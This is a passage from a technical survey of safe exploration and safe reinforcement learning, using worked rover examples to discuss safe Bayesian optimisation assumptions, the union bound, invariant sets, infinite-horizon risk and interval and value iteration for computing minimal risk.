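| theorem, with B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| theorem, with B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below 1%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. The limit for each function matters because a designer has only one function to deal with. The fixed intervals in this test were also wider than those of the simulated Mars rover, which extended only 1.4 standard deviations, although the violation rates on these functions do not apply to a map of Mars.

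The second criticism concerns the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of expressing the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Calculations from finitely many values, like the one for two cells above, give only lower bounds. Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem, because twice the correct value stopped two-thirds of the runs from exploring. The designer also can't tune B by trial and error, because the tuning could itself cause accidents. The assumption is still common. For example, Vignola and colleagues (2026) assume a known kernel and norm bound for the dynamics that their agent learns.

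*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that heuristics often invalidate the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That may be enough for a laboratory robot that survives a fall, but it is a poor reason to use them on a rover that nobody can repair.

### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation". It certifies a point x if some earlier reading y, taken at a safe point x′, satisfies

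y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at x′ is at least y − E, and it can't fall faster than L on the way to x. If L, E and the starting set are right, every step is safe with certainty, so the confidence failure probability Δ is zero. The Gaussian process now only chooses where to measure next, and a bad kernel wastes time without making the agent unsafe.

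LoSBO had no violations in the same tests, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. It also found better settings than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. However, the researchers calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which a designer facing an unknown function can't do. They also have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and they suspect that it sometimes doesn't.

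The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm of Murali and colleagues also needs no norm bound, but it uses L both to account for the error from averaging nearby readings and to certify other cells. An error in L therefore affects both steps. If the algorithm averages readings within 2 metres and the designer sets L to 3 when it should be 5, the lower bound can be 4 too high at a measured cell and 6 too high one metre further on.

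Papers disagree on whether L is easier to find than the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leaves users to judge each case. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* replies that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Estimating L from data during the run is circular, because every measurement must be safe, including those taken before the estimate exists.

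That paper's own method estimates the norm from data. In each round it generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, calculates their norms, and uses a value near the top of the range as B. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. The method also tuned a real pendulum controller for 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

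The theorem is weaker than these results suggest. With the settings in the experiments, it gives 99% confidence that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which the paper acknowledges amounts to a prior belief about the function. Instead of guessing a number, the designer has to trust the way the random functions are generated.

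Work on such repairs continues. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) treats the intervals differently and proves safety for each iteration, but not for the whole run.

### Judging safety from visible features

Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, drop both the kernel and the Lipschitz constant. They argue that smoothness fails in settings such as driving, where safety changes sharply if a pedestrian is present. Their agent still has known, deterministic transitions, but its sensors also describe nearby cells. Each description is a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s), scaled to have length at most 1. The safety score is

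g(s) = μ( φ(s)ᵀθ )

where θ is an unknown list of weights and μ is a known increasing function, called the link. In a linear model, μ(x) = x. The logistic link is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. A boulder next to flat ground is no problem for this model as long as the two look different to the sensors.

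The paper assumes noisy numerical readings of g, but the logistic model also suits yes-or-no feedback. If 1 stands for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", the average reading at s is g(s) and the errors are bounded, as the noise assumption requires. The guarantee g(s) ≥ h then only limits the chance of an "unsafe" reading. This is harmless if such a reading is a sensor error, but if it is an accident, h = 0.99 allows a 1% risk at each step, and the chance of at least one accident over 200 independent steps could reach 87%.

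After t measurements, the agent calculates the best-fitting weights θ̃ and the matrix W = Σ φφᵀ, summed over the cells where it has taken measurements. For a cell whose features it has seen, the confidence bound is

| g(s) − μ(φ(s)ᵀθ̃) | ≤ β · √( φ(s)ᵀ W⁻¹ φ(s) ), with β = (3 L_μ σ / ξ) · √(ln(3/δ))

Here σ describes the noise, and L_μ and ξ are the largest and smallest slopes of the link over the relevant range. The square root measures how unfamiliar a cell is. Suppose the rover has taken 100 measurements on pure rock, with features (1, 0), and one on pure sand, with features (0, 1). The root is 0.1 for rock and 1 for sand, so the interval for sand is ten times as wide. Cells beyond sensor range get a lower bound of 0, so the agent never enters a cell before sensing it.

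The bound holds only if the measurements are varied and numerous enough. The smallest eigenvalue of W, which is low if some combination of features is rare in the data, must be at least

512 σ² M² ξ⁻⁴ (d² + ln(1/δ))

where M is the largest curvature of the link. For a linear model M is zero, so it is enough that the data cover every feature. The logistic link is far more demanding. With yes-or-no readings, three features, δ = 0.05 and a weight vector of length 1, the condition requires at least 350,000 measurements. In their logistic experiment, Wachi and colleagues supplied 40 samples at the start. Under the same assumptions, 40 could be enough only if σ were about 0.005, a hundredth of its value for yes-or-no readings.

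The safety proof also has a gap. Its bound covers the estimate after one set of measurements, but the theorem is about safety at every step, and the proof doesn't divide δ among the steps. Dividing δ among 400 steps and 625 cells would close this part of the gap and only roughly double β.

Despite these gaps, the method took no unsafe actions on random 25 by 25 grids, compared with an average of 3.4 for a version that ignored safety. The Gaussian process methods were equally safe but learned more slowly, and did not finish in reasonable time on a 150 by 150 grid. In a simulated navigation task with the logistic link, the method again took no unsafe actions, while three standard deep learning algorithms took some. The grids favoured the method because the researchers generated the safety scores from a linear model of the features. On real ground, the method would give two cells that look identical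 the same score, even if one had ice under the dust.

### What a designer can check

Data collected before deployment can refute most of these assumptions but can't confirm them. For example, two readings can show that L is too small, but no set of readings can show that it is large enough for ground the rover has not visited.

| Assumption | Possible check before deployment | What remains on trust |
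|---|---|---|
| Safe starting set | survey it directly | that it stays safe |
| Lipschitz constant | compare with physics, simulations and existing maps | that new ground is no more abrupt |
| Norm bound | calculate a lower bound from data | the upper bound itself |
| Kernel | test its predictions on similar terrain | that the new terrain is similar |
| Measurement noise | test the sensor repeatedly against known slopes | that it behaves the same in the field |
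| Unchanging hazards | repeat a survey after some time | that nothing changes faster later |
| Features and link | test predictions on data not used for fitting | that no hazard is invisible to the sensors |

The third row is the weakest, which is a good reason to prefer a Lipschitz constant to a norm bound. A geologist can dispute a claim that the ground never steepens by more than 5 degrees per metre, but has no comparable way to judge whether the norm of g is below 10.

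## Why does a one-step guarantee break when transitions are random?

Suppose the rover knows the safety function g exactly, so the assumptions in the last section don't matter. On firm ground, it can stay safe forever by checking each move and keeping a way back. On loose sand, where moves have random outcomes, these checks are not enough. Small risks at each step add up over a trip, a move that is safe in itself can leave the rover with no safe next move, and the rover can't be sure of getting back.

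### Small risks add up

If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in T steps is

1 − 0.99^T

With a 1% risk of a violation at each step, the chance of at least one violation is 39.5% over 50 steps and 63.4% over 100. To keep the total at 5% over 50 steps, the designer has to hold the risk at each step to about 0.1%. SafeMDP avoided this problem because its rover's moves were deterministic, but a rover on sand takes a new risk with every step.

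Real risks are seldom independent, so designers often use the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Let A_t be the event that step t is unsafe. For two steps,

Pr(A₁ or A₂) = Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) − Pr(A₁ and A₂)

Dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side larger. Adding further steps one at a time in the same way gives

Pr(at least one violation) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + … + Pr(A_T)

This holds however the steps depend on each other. It is the earlier inequality Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] in another form, because the expected number of unsafe steps is the sum of the probabilities on the right. The bound exceeds the true risk by the expected number of violations after the first. It is therefore exact if no trip ever has two violations, and loose if violations come in clusters. With a 1% risk at each of 50 steps, the bound is always 50%, but the true figure depends on the pattern:

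| Pattern of violations | Trips with at least one violation |
|---|---|
| The same 1% of trips are unsafe at every step | 1% |
| Steps are independent | 39.5% |
| No trip is unsafe more than once | 50% |

The union bound is popular because it is a sum over steps. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the total risk limit equally among the steps, so a 5% limit over 50 steps allows 0.1% per step. Wachi and colleagues (2023) also start from the sum, then turn it into a constraint the agent can check at each step. The bound also works for blocks of several steps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a guarantee for the next n steps and adds up the risks of consecutive blocks, so its limit on the total risk grows linearly with time.

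The union bound is overly cautious. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that it ignores correlations between steps, so it becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. Suppose a gust has a 1% chance of pushing a drone too close to a wall and holding it there for a second. If the designer checks the drone's position ten times in that second, the union bound is 10%. With a hundred checks it is 100%, although the true risk is still 1%.

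*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) distinguishes two problems with this caution. A planner that uses the bound penalizes a policy for every step outside the safe set, even though the first such step already violates the requirement, so it chooses a worse policy. Using the bound to evaluate the finished policy then understates its safety. The paper's method counts at most one violation per trip, and in the paper's simulations it performed better than the method based on the bound. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020), policies trained to satisfy the bound were also much safer than required, which usually means that they earned less reward than they could have.

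A risk limit that holds in every state gives a slightly better result than the union bound. Let q_t be the probability that the rover is still safe after t steps. If the risk of the next step is at most ε in every state where the rover might then be, whatever happened before, then

q_{t+1} ≥ (1 − ε) · q_t, and so q_T ≥ (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the total risk is at most 39.5%, even if the steps are not independent. The 50% in the last row of the table is impossible under this condition. In that example, 49% of trips have already had their violation before step 50, so a violation in 1% of all trips at that step means a risk of nearly 2% for the trips that are still safe, which is above the limit of 1%.

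*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to extend a one-step certificate to k steps. The certificate limits the chance of leaving the set of states where it holds. Limiting only the chance of entering an unsafe state is weaker, because the rover might move to a safe state where the limit no longer holds.

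### Dead ends

Suppose the rover can reach its goal by a shortcut or by a longer route that is certain to be safe. The shortcut leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to an icy slope with probability 0.2. The slope itself is safe, since the rover can stand on it without tipping over, but every action there ends in a pit.

Neither the goal nor the slope is an unsafe state, so the one-step risk of the short cut is zero. The two-step risk is

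0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

A stricter threshold does not help, because the shortcut passes a one-step check even when the accepted risk is zero. The same check rejects every action once the rover is on the slope, but by then the rover has no safe alternative.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) still uses such a check. It counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step, and a policy as safe if it takes a safe action in every state where some action is unsafe. In this example, the short cut counts as a safe action, but no policy counts as safe, not even one that always goes the long way round, because every action on the slope is unsafe. The definition makes sense if there are no dead ends. If every safe state has a safe action, an agent that always takes one stays safe forever.

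Deterministic systems have dead ends too, like the car in front of the brick wall. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, where the agent satisfies its constraints now, from the feasible set, where it will keep satisfying them under its current policy. Each state is either in the feasible set or outside it if transitions are deterministic, but if they are random, the agent may have only some probability of staying safe from a given state.

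Labelling the slope unsafe corrects the short cut's one-step risk to 20%. But suppose that one action on the slope gets the rover off it safely half the time. The short cut's true risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, but the one-step check gives 20% if the slope is labelled unsafe and 0% if it is labelled safe. To get the right answer, the designer has to replace the label with the slope's minimal risk, 0.5, which depends on the minimal risk of the states that come after it.

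A check that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can still miss danger beyond its last step. If the slope were long enough for the rover to slide for five steps before reaching the pit, a five-step check at the start would miss it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives the example of a driver who accelerates towards a green light. This may be safe at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may be too close to stop. The paper considers adding future transitions to its safety model but gives two reasons against it. The designer would have to know the dynamics, and the model would need much more computation. Only the second reason applies when the dynamics are already known.

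### Two ways to define a way back

SafeMDP keeps its rover out of dead ends by requiring a way back to the safe set. If an action has several possible outcomes, "leads back to the safe set" can mean two things. Let Q be the safe set. A state s meets the strict condition if there is an action a such that

Pr( s′ in Q | s, a ) = 1

so that every possible next state is in Q. It meets the looser condition if there is an action a such that

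Pr( s′ in Q | s, a ) ≥ p

for some chosen p, such as 0.95. A set in which every state meets the strict condition is a robust controlled invariant set, in the terms of Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*. Once inside such a set, the agent can stay there forever with certainty, as on firm ground.

The strict condition may allow almost nothing. Suppose a strip of sand ten cells long runs down from firm ground to a crater. On the sand, every command, including "stay put", has a one in ten chance of sliding the rover one cell downhill. From the lowest cell the rover might slide into the crater, so that cell is excluded. From the next cell up it might slide into the excluded cell, so that cell is excluded too. The same reasoning excludes all ten cells. Yet if the rover starts in the top cell and always drives uphill, its chance of ever falling into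 the crater is about one in four billion.

Heck and colleagues make the same objection to classical shields, which may block most actions because they block any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that requiring a guaranteed return is too restrictive in most environments, because there is nearly always some very unlucky sequence of events that would break the system.

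Each time the agent relies on the looser condition, the guaranteed probability falls. With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.95^10, or about 60%, for a ten-step return path and 7.7% for staying in the set over 50 steps. These are lower bounds, since a state outside Q may still be safe, but the condition gives no guarantee there. Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to sets of "safe states" did not apply to SafeMDP, but it applies here because the agent takes the risk again each time it repeats a move.

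Gao and colleagues avoid the loss within a fixed horizon of N steps by applying p to the whole horizon. From every state in their set, some policy must keep the agent in the set for all N steps with probability at least p. To find the largest such set, they start with all the allowed states, calculate the highest achievable probability for each, and remove those below p. Removing states can lower the probabilities of the others, so they repeat the calculation until no more states are removed.

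In one example, a controller adjusts a room's heating and cooling every minute to keep the temperature between 23 and 28 °C. The disturbances are normally distributed, so they have no upper limit, and no part of the range meets the strict condition. But from any temperature in the range, the controller can keep it within the range for 50 minutes with probability at least 0.98. In 1,000 simulated runs starting at 23 °C, the estimated probability of falling below the range was 0.015, within the permitted 0.02.

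The guarantee lasts 50 minutes. If the room is still within the range at the end, the next 50 minutes are also safe with probability at least 0.98. A day has about 29 such periods, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a whole day is 0.98^29, or about 56%.

### Safety without a time limit

Over an infinite horizon, the room is certain to leave the range. At every temperature and every setting of the controls, the chance of leaving in the next minute is greater than some fixed positive number. In general, if the risk at each step is at least ε > 0 whatever the agent does, its chance of surviving T steps is at most

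(1 − ε)^T

which tends to zero as T grows. The danger need not be present at every step. It is enough that, from every state the agent might be in, the chance of failure within the next N steps is at least some fixed c > 0. The agent then survives k blocks of N steps with probability at most (1 − c)^k, which also tends to zero.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example. The state is a number that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step, the controller chooses a new value, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. The best choice is always 0, but even then the noise takes the state out of range with a probability of more than 30% at each step. The chance of staying in range for ten steps is about 2%. Because an infinite-horizon guarantee is impossible here, the paper instead bounds the probability of leaving the safe set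 within K steps.

Eventual failure is not certain if the risks shrink fast enough. Let p_t be the risk at step t for an agent that has been safe until then. The probability of staying safe forever is

(1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · (1 − p₃) · …

If every p_t is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Risks of 1%/t² add up to about 1.6%, so by the union bound the agent stays safe forever with probability at least 98.3%. Risks of 1%/t also shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so the agent is certain to fail eventually. The chance of failure reaches one half only after about 10^30 steps.

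For example, the risks would shrink fast enough on a strip of sand that went uphill forever. A rover that starts in the lowest cell and always drives uphill has a 10% chance of sliding into the crater at the first step. After that it tends to get further from the crater, so its total risk over all time is 11.1%. No set of cells on this strip meets the strict condition, because the rover can always slide out of the lowest cell in the set.

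On a finite map, the rover cannot keep getting further from danger. Gao and colleagues show that it therefore has a positive probability of staying safe forever only if the safe region contains a set that meets the strict condition. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a similar result for continuous states and a fixed policy. The system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They assume a closed and bounded safe region, continuous dynamics, and disturbances drawn independently from one distribution on a known, bounded range, every part of which has positive probability.

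So over an infinite horizon, the strict condition has to hold only in part of the safe region. The agent may take risks on its way to that part, but none after it arrives. Wu, Ong and Xue use this to divide the problem in two. They first look for a set that the system never leaves, which requires knowing the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities. Then they use samples of the disturbances to limit the risk of failing to reach that set safely within a finite time.

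A single safe state is enough to make a lasting guarantee possible if the agent can stay in it. In another example from Gao and colleagues, a robot moves among obstacles on a four-by-four grid and drifts sideways on 20% of its forward moves. Once the robot enters one particular safe cell, it never leaves. The researchers found a set of starting positions from which the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 0.9.

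Ending the task has the same effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) defines risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal state, and the process stops as soon as it reaches either. By this definition, the short cut past the icy slope has a risk of 20% however long the horizon. If the operators send the rover out again after every success and it always takes the short cut, its chance of surviving ten trips is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

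A refuge protects the agent forever only if the probability of leaving it is exactly zero. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) warns that a bound on a model's one-step error does not generally extend to an infinite horizon. Suppose a model puts the chance of slipping from the refuge into a pit at zero, but the true chance is one in a million per step. This adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk over 200 steps, but it lowers the probability of staying in the refuge forever from 1 to 0.

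## How is the smallest achievable risk over many steps computed?

The minimal risk of a state depends on the minimal risk of the states that can follow it. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can therefore compute it backwards from the last step, where there are no later states to consider. This gives the exact minimal risk for any finite horizon. An infinite horizon takes more care, and large state spaces can make either calculation impractical.

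### Working backwards from the last step

The probability of staying safe throughout is not a sum over steps, but a product works instead. Score each state 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and multiply the scores along a trip. The result is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. Abate and colleagues (2008) used this product to get a backward recursion, which Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive term by term. Let W_n(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of being safe now and for the next n steps. Then

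W_0(s) = safe(s)

W_n(s) = safe(s) · max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · W_{n−1}(s′)

- The factor safe(s) is the score of the present state. If it is 0, the whole product is 0, so later good behaviour can't make up for a violation.
- W_{n−1}(s′) is the best chance of staying safe from the next state, which the previous round of the calculation has already supplied.
- The sum weights these chances by the known transition probabilities.
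- The maximum picks the action with the highest sum.

The minimal risk over n steps from state s is V_n(s) = 1 − W_n(s), so V_min for a trip of T steps is V_T. If the safety function scores actions as well as states, the score goes inside the maximum over actions.

Take again the rover that can reach its goal by a long, safe route or by a short cut that lands it on an icy slope with probability 0.2. This time the slope has an escape action, which gets the rover to the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise drops it into the pit. Every other action there ends in the pit. The recursion gives these chances of staying safe:

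| Steps left | Goal | Slope | Pit | Start, taking the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 |

Further rounds don't change the values. The minimal risk is 0.3 for the slope and 0.06 for the short cut. With only one step left, the short cut carries no risk because the trip ends before the rover can fall. A risk limit of 0.05 forbids the short cut, while a limit of 0.10 allows it, provided the rover uses the escape action if it lands on the slope. The start has a minimal risk of 0 because the long route gives the maximum there.

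### Why the state and the time left are enough

The recursion picks one action for each state and number of remaining steps. Choosing actions at random or using the path taken so far would not lower the risk further.

Choosing between actions at random doesn't help, because the chance of staying safe is then a weighted average of the actions' chances, which can't exceed the best of them. On the slope, tossing a fair coin between the escape action and any other lowers the rover's chance of survival from 70% to 35%. Remembering the past doesn't help either, because the trip has failed once the rover has been unsafe, and until then its chance of staying safe depends on where it is and how many steps remain, not on how it got there.

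*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) proves the same for continuous states if the set of actions is closed and bounded and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action.

The safest action can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose the rover is on a ledge where waiting carries a 2% risk per step, while leaving carries a one-time risk of 10%, after which the rover is safe. With five steps left, waiting until the end has a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, so the rover should wait. With six steps left, waiting has a risk of 11.4%, so the rover should leave immediately.

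Over an infinite horizon, the choice of action doesn't need to depend on how many steps remain. If there are finitely many states and actions, one fixed action per state is then enough to achieve the minimal risk, as Quatmann and Katoen (2018) note in *Sound Value Iteration*. These results assume that safety is the only aim. An agent that also seeks reward may do better by using memory or choosing actions randomly.

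### An equation with too many solutions

If safety has to last forever, the recursion has no last step to start from. Minimal risk still has to be consistent from one state to the next:

V(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise V(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Unfortunately this equation usually has many solutions. The rover stays at the goal once it arrives, so the equation there reads V(goal) = V(goal), which any number satisfies. Each choice leads to a different solution for the rest of the map:

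| V(goal) | Slope | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right solution is the smallest one, called the least fixed point. Suppose V_0 is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to V_0 n times gives V_n, the minimal risk over n steps. Any non-negative solution is at least as large as V_0 everywhere, and applying the right-hand side to both preserves the order, so every such solution is at least as large as V_n for every n. With finitely many states and actions, V_n rises towards the true infinite-horizon risk as n grows, so no non-negative solution is smaller than that risk.

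With infinitely many actions, the limit of the minimal finite-horizon risks can differ from the minimal infinite-horizon risk. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an agent starts at 0 and can jump to any positive whole number. It must then move down by one at each step, and the number 1 is unsafe. For any finite horizon n, the agent can jump far enough to avoid reaching 1 within n steps, so the minimal risk is 0. Over an infinite horizon, the minimal risk is 1 because the agent eventually reaches the number 1 wherever it jumps.

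### Finding the states with no risk

A designer can find the states with an infinite-horizon risk of exactly 0 without calculating any probabilities. The procedure starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes every state in which each action has some possible successor outside the current set, until nothing changes. The remaining states form the robust controlled invariant set of the previous section, which is the largest set of safe states where each state has an action that keeps every possible successor inside the set. On a finite map, the procedure stops after at most as many rounds as there are states.

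In the icy-slope example, the set excludes the pit from the beginning. The first round removes the slope, since even the escape action can end in the pit. The starting state stays in the set because the long route never leaves it.

Setting V to 0 on every state in this set also leaves the equation with only one solution on a finite map. A rover outside the set can't wander forever among safe states outside it, because any group of states that allowed this would have survived the removal. So whatever the rover does, it eventually either enters the zero-risk set or becomes unsafe, and its minimal risk is 1 minus its best chance of reaching the set before becoming unsafe.

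### Bounds from below and from above

The standard way to solve the equation is value iteration, which computes V_1, V_2, V_3 and so on until the values barely change. But V_n counts only accidents within n steps, so it approaches the true risk from below, whereas a safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

The usual stopping rule makes this worse. Suppose every step carries a risk of one in ten million, whatever the rover does. The rover is then certain to fail eventually, so the true risk is 1. The first iteration raises the estimate from 0 to one in ten million. This change is smaller than a typical tolerance of one in a million, so the program stops and reports almost no risk.

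Widely used software has the same weakness. Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and Storm, two programs for analysing MDPs, on a small model in which the highest probability of reaching a target state was 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. If the target state had been an accident, they would have understated the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

Interval iteration fixes this by running two copies of the calculation, one starting with a risk of 0 on the undecided states and the other with a risk of 1. Each round applies the right-hand side of the equation to both. The lower values can only rise, the upper values can only fall, and the smallest achievable risk always lies between them. The program stops when the gap is small enough, but the upper value is a valid guarantee even if the program stops early.

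However, the upper values may never come down to the true risk. If the designer hasn't set V(goal) to 0, it starts at 1 and stays there, because a rover at the goal never leaves it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the upper bound is then often 1. For minimal risk, the remedy is to set the values of the zero-risk states to 0 first. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) do the equivalent by finding groups of safe states in which the agent can circulate forever, called end components, and merging them all into a single safe state.

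They also prove how many iterations are enough. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final outcome, safe or unsafe. A gap of at most ε then takes no more than

I · ⌈ ln ε / ln(1 − η^I) ⌉

iterations. This is extremely pessimistic. For the ten-cell strip of sand above the crater, η is 0.1 and I is 10, and the formula gives 1.4 trillion iterations for a gap of one in a million. In fact fewer than 50 are enough, because a rover that drives uphill soon gets off the sand.

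Other models really are slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's small example, interval iteration was correct but took about 300,000 iterations. Their own method, sound value iteration, gets an upper bound out of the progress so far. Fix a policy, and let b(s) be the chance that the rover becomes unsafe within k steps and u(s) the chance that its fate is still undecided after k steps. If m is the highest risk of any undecided state, then in that state

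m ≤ b + u · m, and so m ≤ b / (1 − u)

The program doesn't know which state is the worst, so it takes the largest value of b/(1 − u) over all of them.

Suppose that at each step a rover has a 1% chance of falling into a pit and a 3% chance of reaching firm ground, and otherwise has to try again. After one step, the chance that it has fallen is b = 0.01 and the chance that it is still trying is u = 0.96, so the bound is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, which is the exact risk. After the same step, interval iteration only bounds the risk between 0.01 and 0.97, and it needs 339 steps to narrow that gap to one in a million. The advantage is smaller on real models. On a large set of benchmarks, the extended version for MDPs was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

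A proposed upper bound is also easy to check. If applying the right-hand side of the equation once doesn't raise the bound in any state, the bound is at least as large as the least fixed point, by the theory of Tkachev and colleagues. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their shield on such a bound because every state then has an action whose expected bound is no higher than that state's current bound. Optimistic value iteration guesses a bound slightly above the lower values and then applies the same check.

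Rounding can make even a correct algorithm give a wrong bound. Kohlen and colleagues therefore round the lower values down and the upper values up, and they used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the iteration, from the mathematics to the low-level code. Such checking is worthwhile, since they report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on one of 78 benchmark models. The code that merges the end components is still unverified.

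### Sets that keep a guarantee alive

Once a designer has the minimal risks, they can easily list the states from which the rover can meet a given limit. The rover may leave these states during a trip that meets the limit, so they do not necessarily form a safe region.

Suppose a rockfall closes the long route and the rover has to leave the start. The start's minimal risk is now 0.06, so with a risk limit of 0.1 it is on the list, as is the goal. But one trip in five passes through the slope, which is not on the list. A rover there has a 30% chance of ending in the pit, and it cannot reduce that chance below the limit.

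The probabilistic invariant sets of Gao and colleagues from the previous section are stricter, because the agent has to stay inside the set itself with probability at least p. For p = 0.9 and a horizon of two or more steps, the start is excluded because the rover stays within the start and the goal only 80% of the time, so the set contains just the goal. For p = 0.7, the start, the slope and the goal together form such a set.

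For a single trip with a fixed risk limit, the list of minimal risks is the right test, since using the invariant set would rule out acceptable trips. An invariant set is better for a machine that keeps running, like the heating controller in the previous section, because the guarantee applies anew from each state the machine occupies while still inside the set.

The union of two invariant sets is also invariant, with the shorter of the two horizons and the lower of the two probabilities. Their intersection may not be invariant, because the policy that keeps the rover in one set may drive it out of the other.

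### The price of a larger model

Each round of the recursion goes once through all the states, actions and possible successors. On a map of 1,600 cells with five actions and two outcomes each, a 200-step trip takes 3.2 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. The trouble begins when position alone doesn't describe the state. If each quantity takes 100 values, the number of states grows as follows:

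| State | Quantities | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| position on a map | 2 | 10,000 |
| position, speed and heading | 4 | 100 million |
| position and velocity in three dimensions | 6 | 1 trillion |

The third model needs eight terabytes just to store one number per state. The second is about as large as the largest models in recent tests. Kohlen and colleagues ran their program on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, on a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory. None reached the ten-minute time limit, and the verified code was as fast as comparable unverified code. The times don't include building the model or merging the end components.

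Linear programming is an alternative to iteration. The designer looks for the smallest numbers W that satisfy

W_n(s) ≥ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · W_{n−1}(s′) for every safe state s and every action a

with W_0 equal to 1 on safe states and every W equal to 0 on unsafe ones. On the icy slope the constraints are W ≥ 0.7 for the escape action and W ≥ 0 for the others, so the smallest solution is 0.7, as before. A linear program can also give the infinite-horizon risk in an amount of time that is polynomial in the size of the model, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this inefficient in practice and use iteration. Gao and colleagues solve a linear program in each round of their search for a finite-horizon invariant set. The infinite-horizon version needs some variables to be whole numbers, which generally makes such problems harder.

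Linear programs are more attractive when the states are continuous, because a designer can then restrict W to weighted sums of a few chosen functions and solve for the weights. Schmid and Lygeros extend this approach to both the highest and lowest probability of staying safe.

### Replacing a continuous world with a finite one

A real rover's position is not a cell number. To apply the recursion, a designer has to divide the continuous space into finitely many regions, which gives a finite abstraction of the original system. The simplest way is to pick one point in each region and use its transition probabilities for the whole region. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the safety probability is at most

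4 · φ · L · δ · T

where φ is the volume of the safe set, L limits how fast the transition density changes with the state and action, δ is the grid spacing and T is the horizon. The error bound grows in proportion to the horizon. If T doubles, the designer has to halve δ to keep the same bound, which means 16 times as many regions in a four-dimensional state space.

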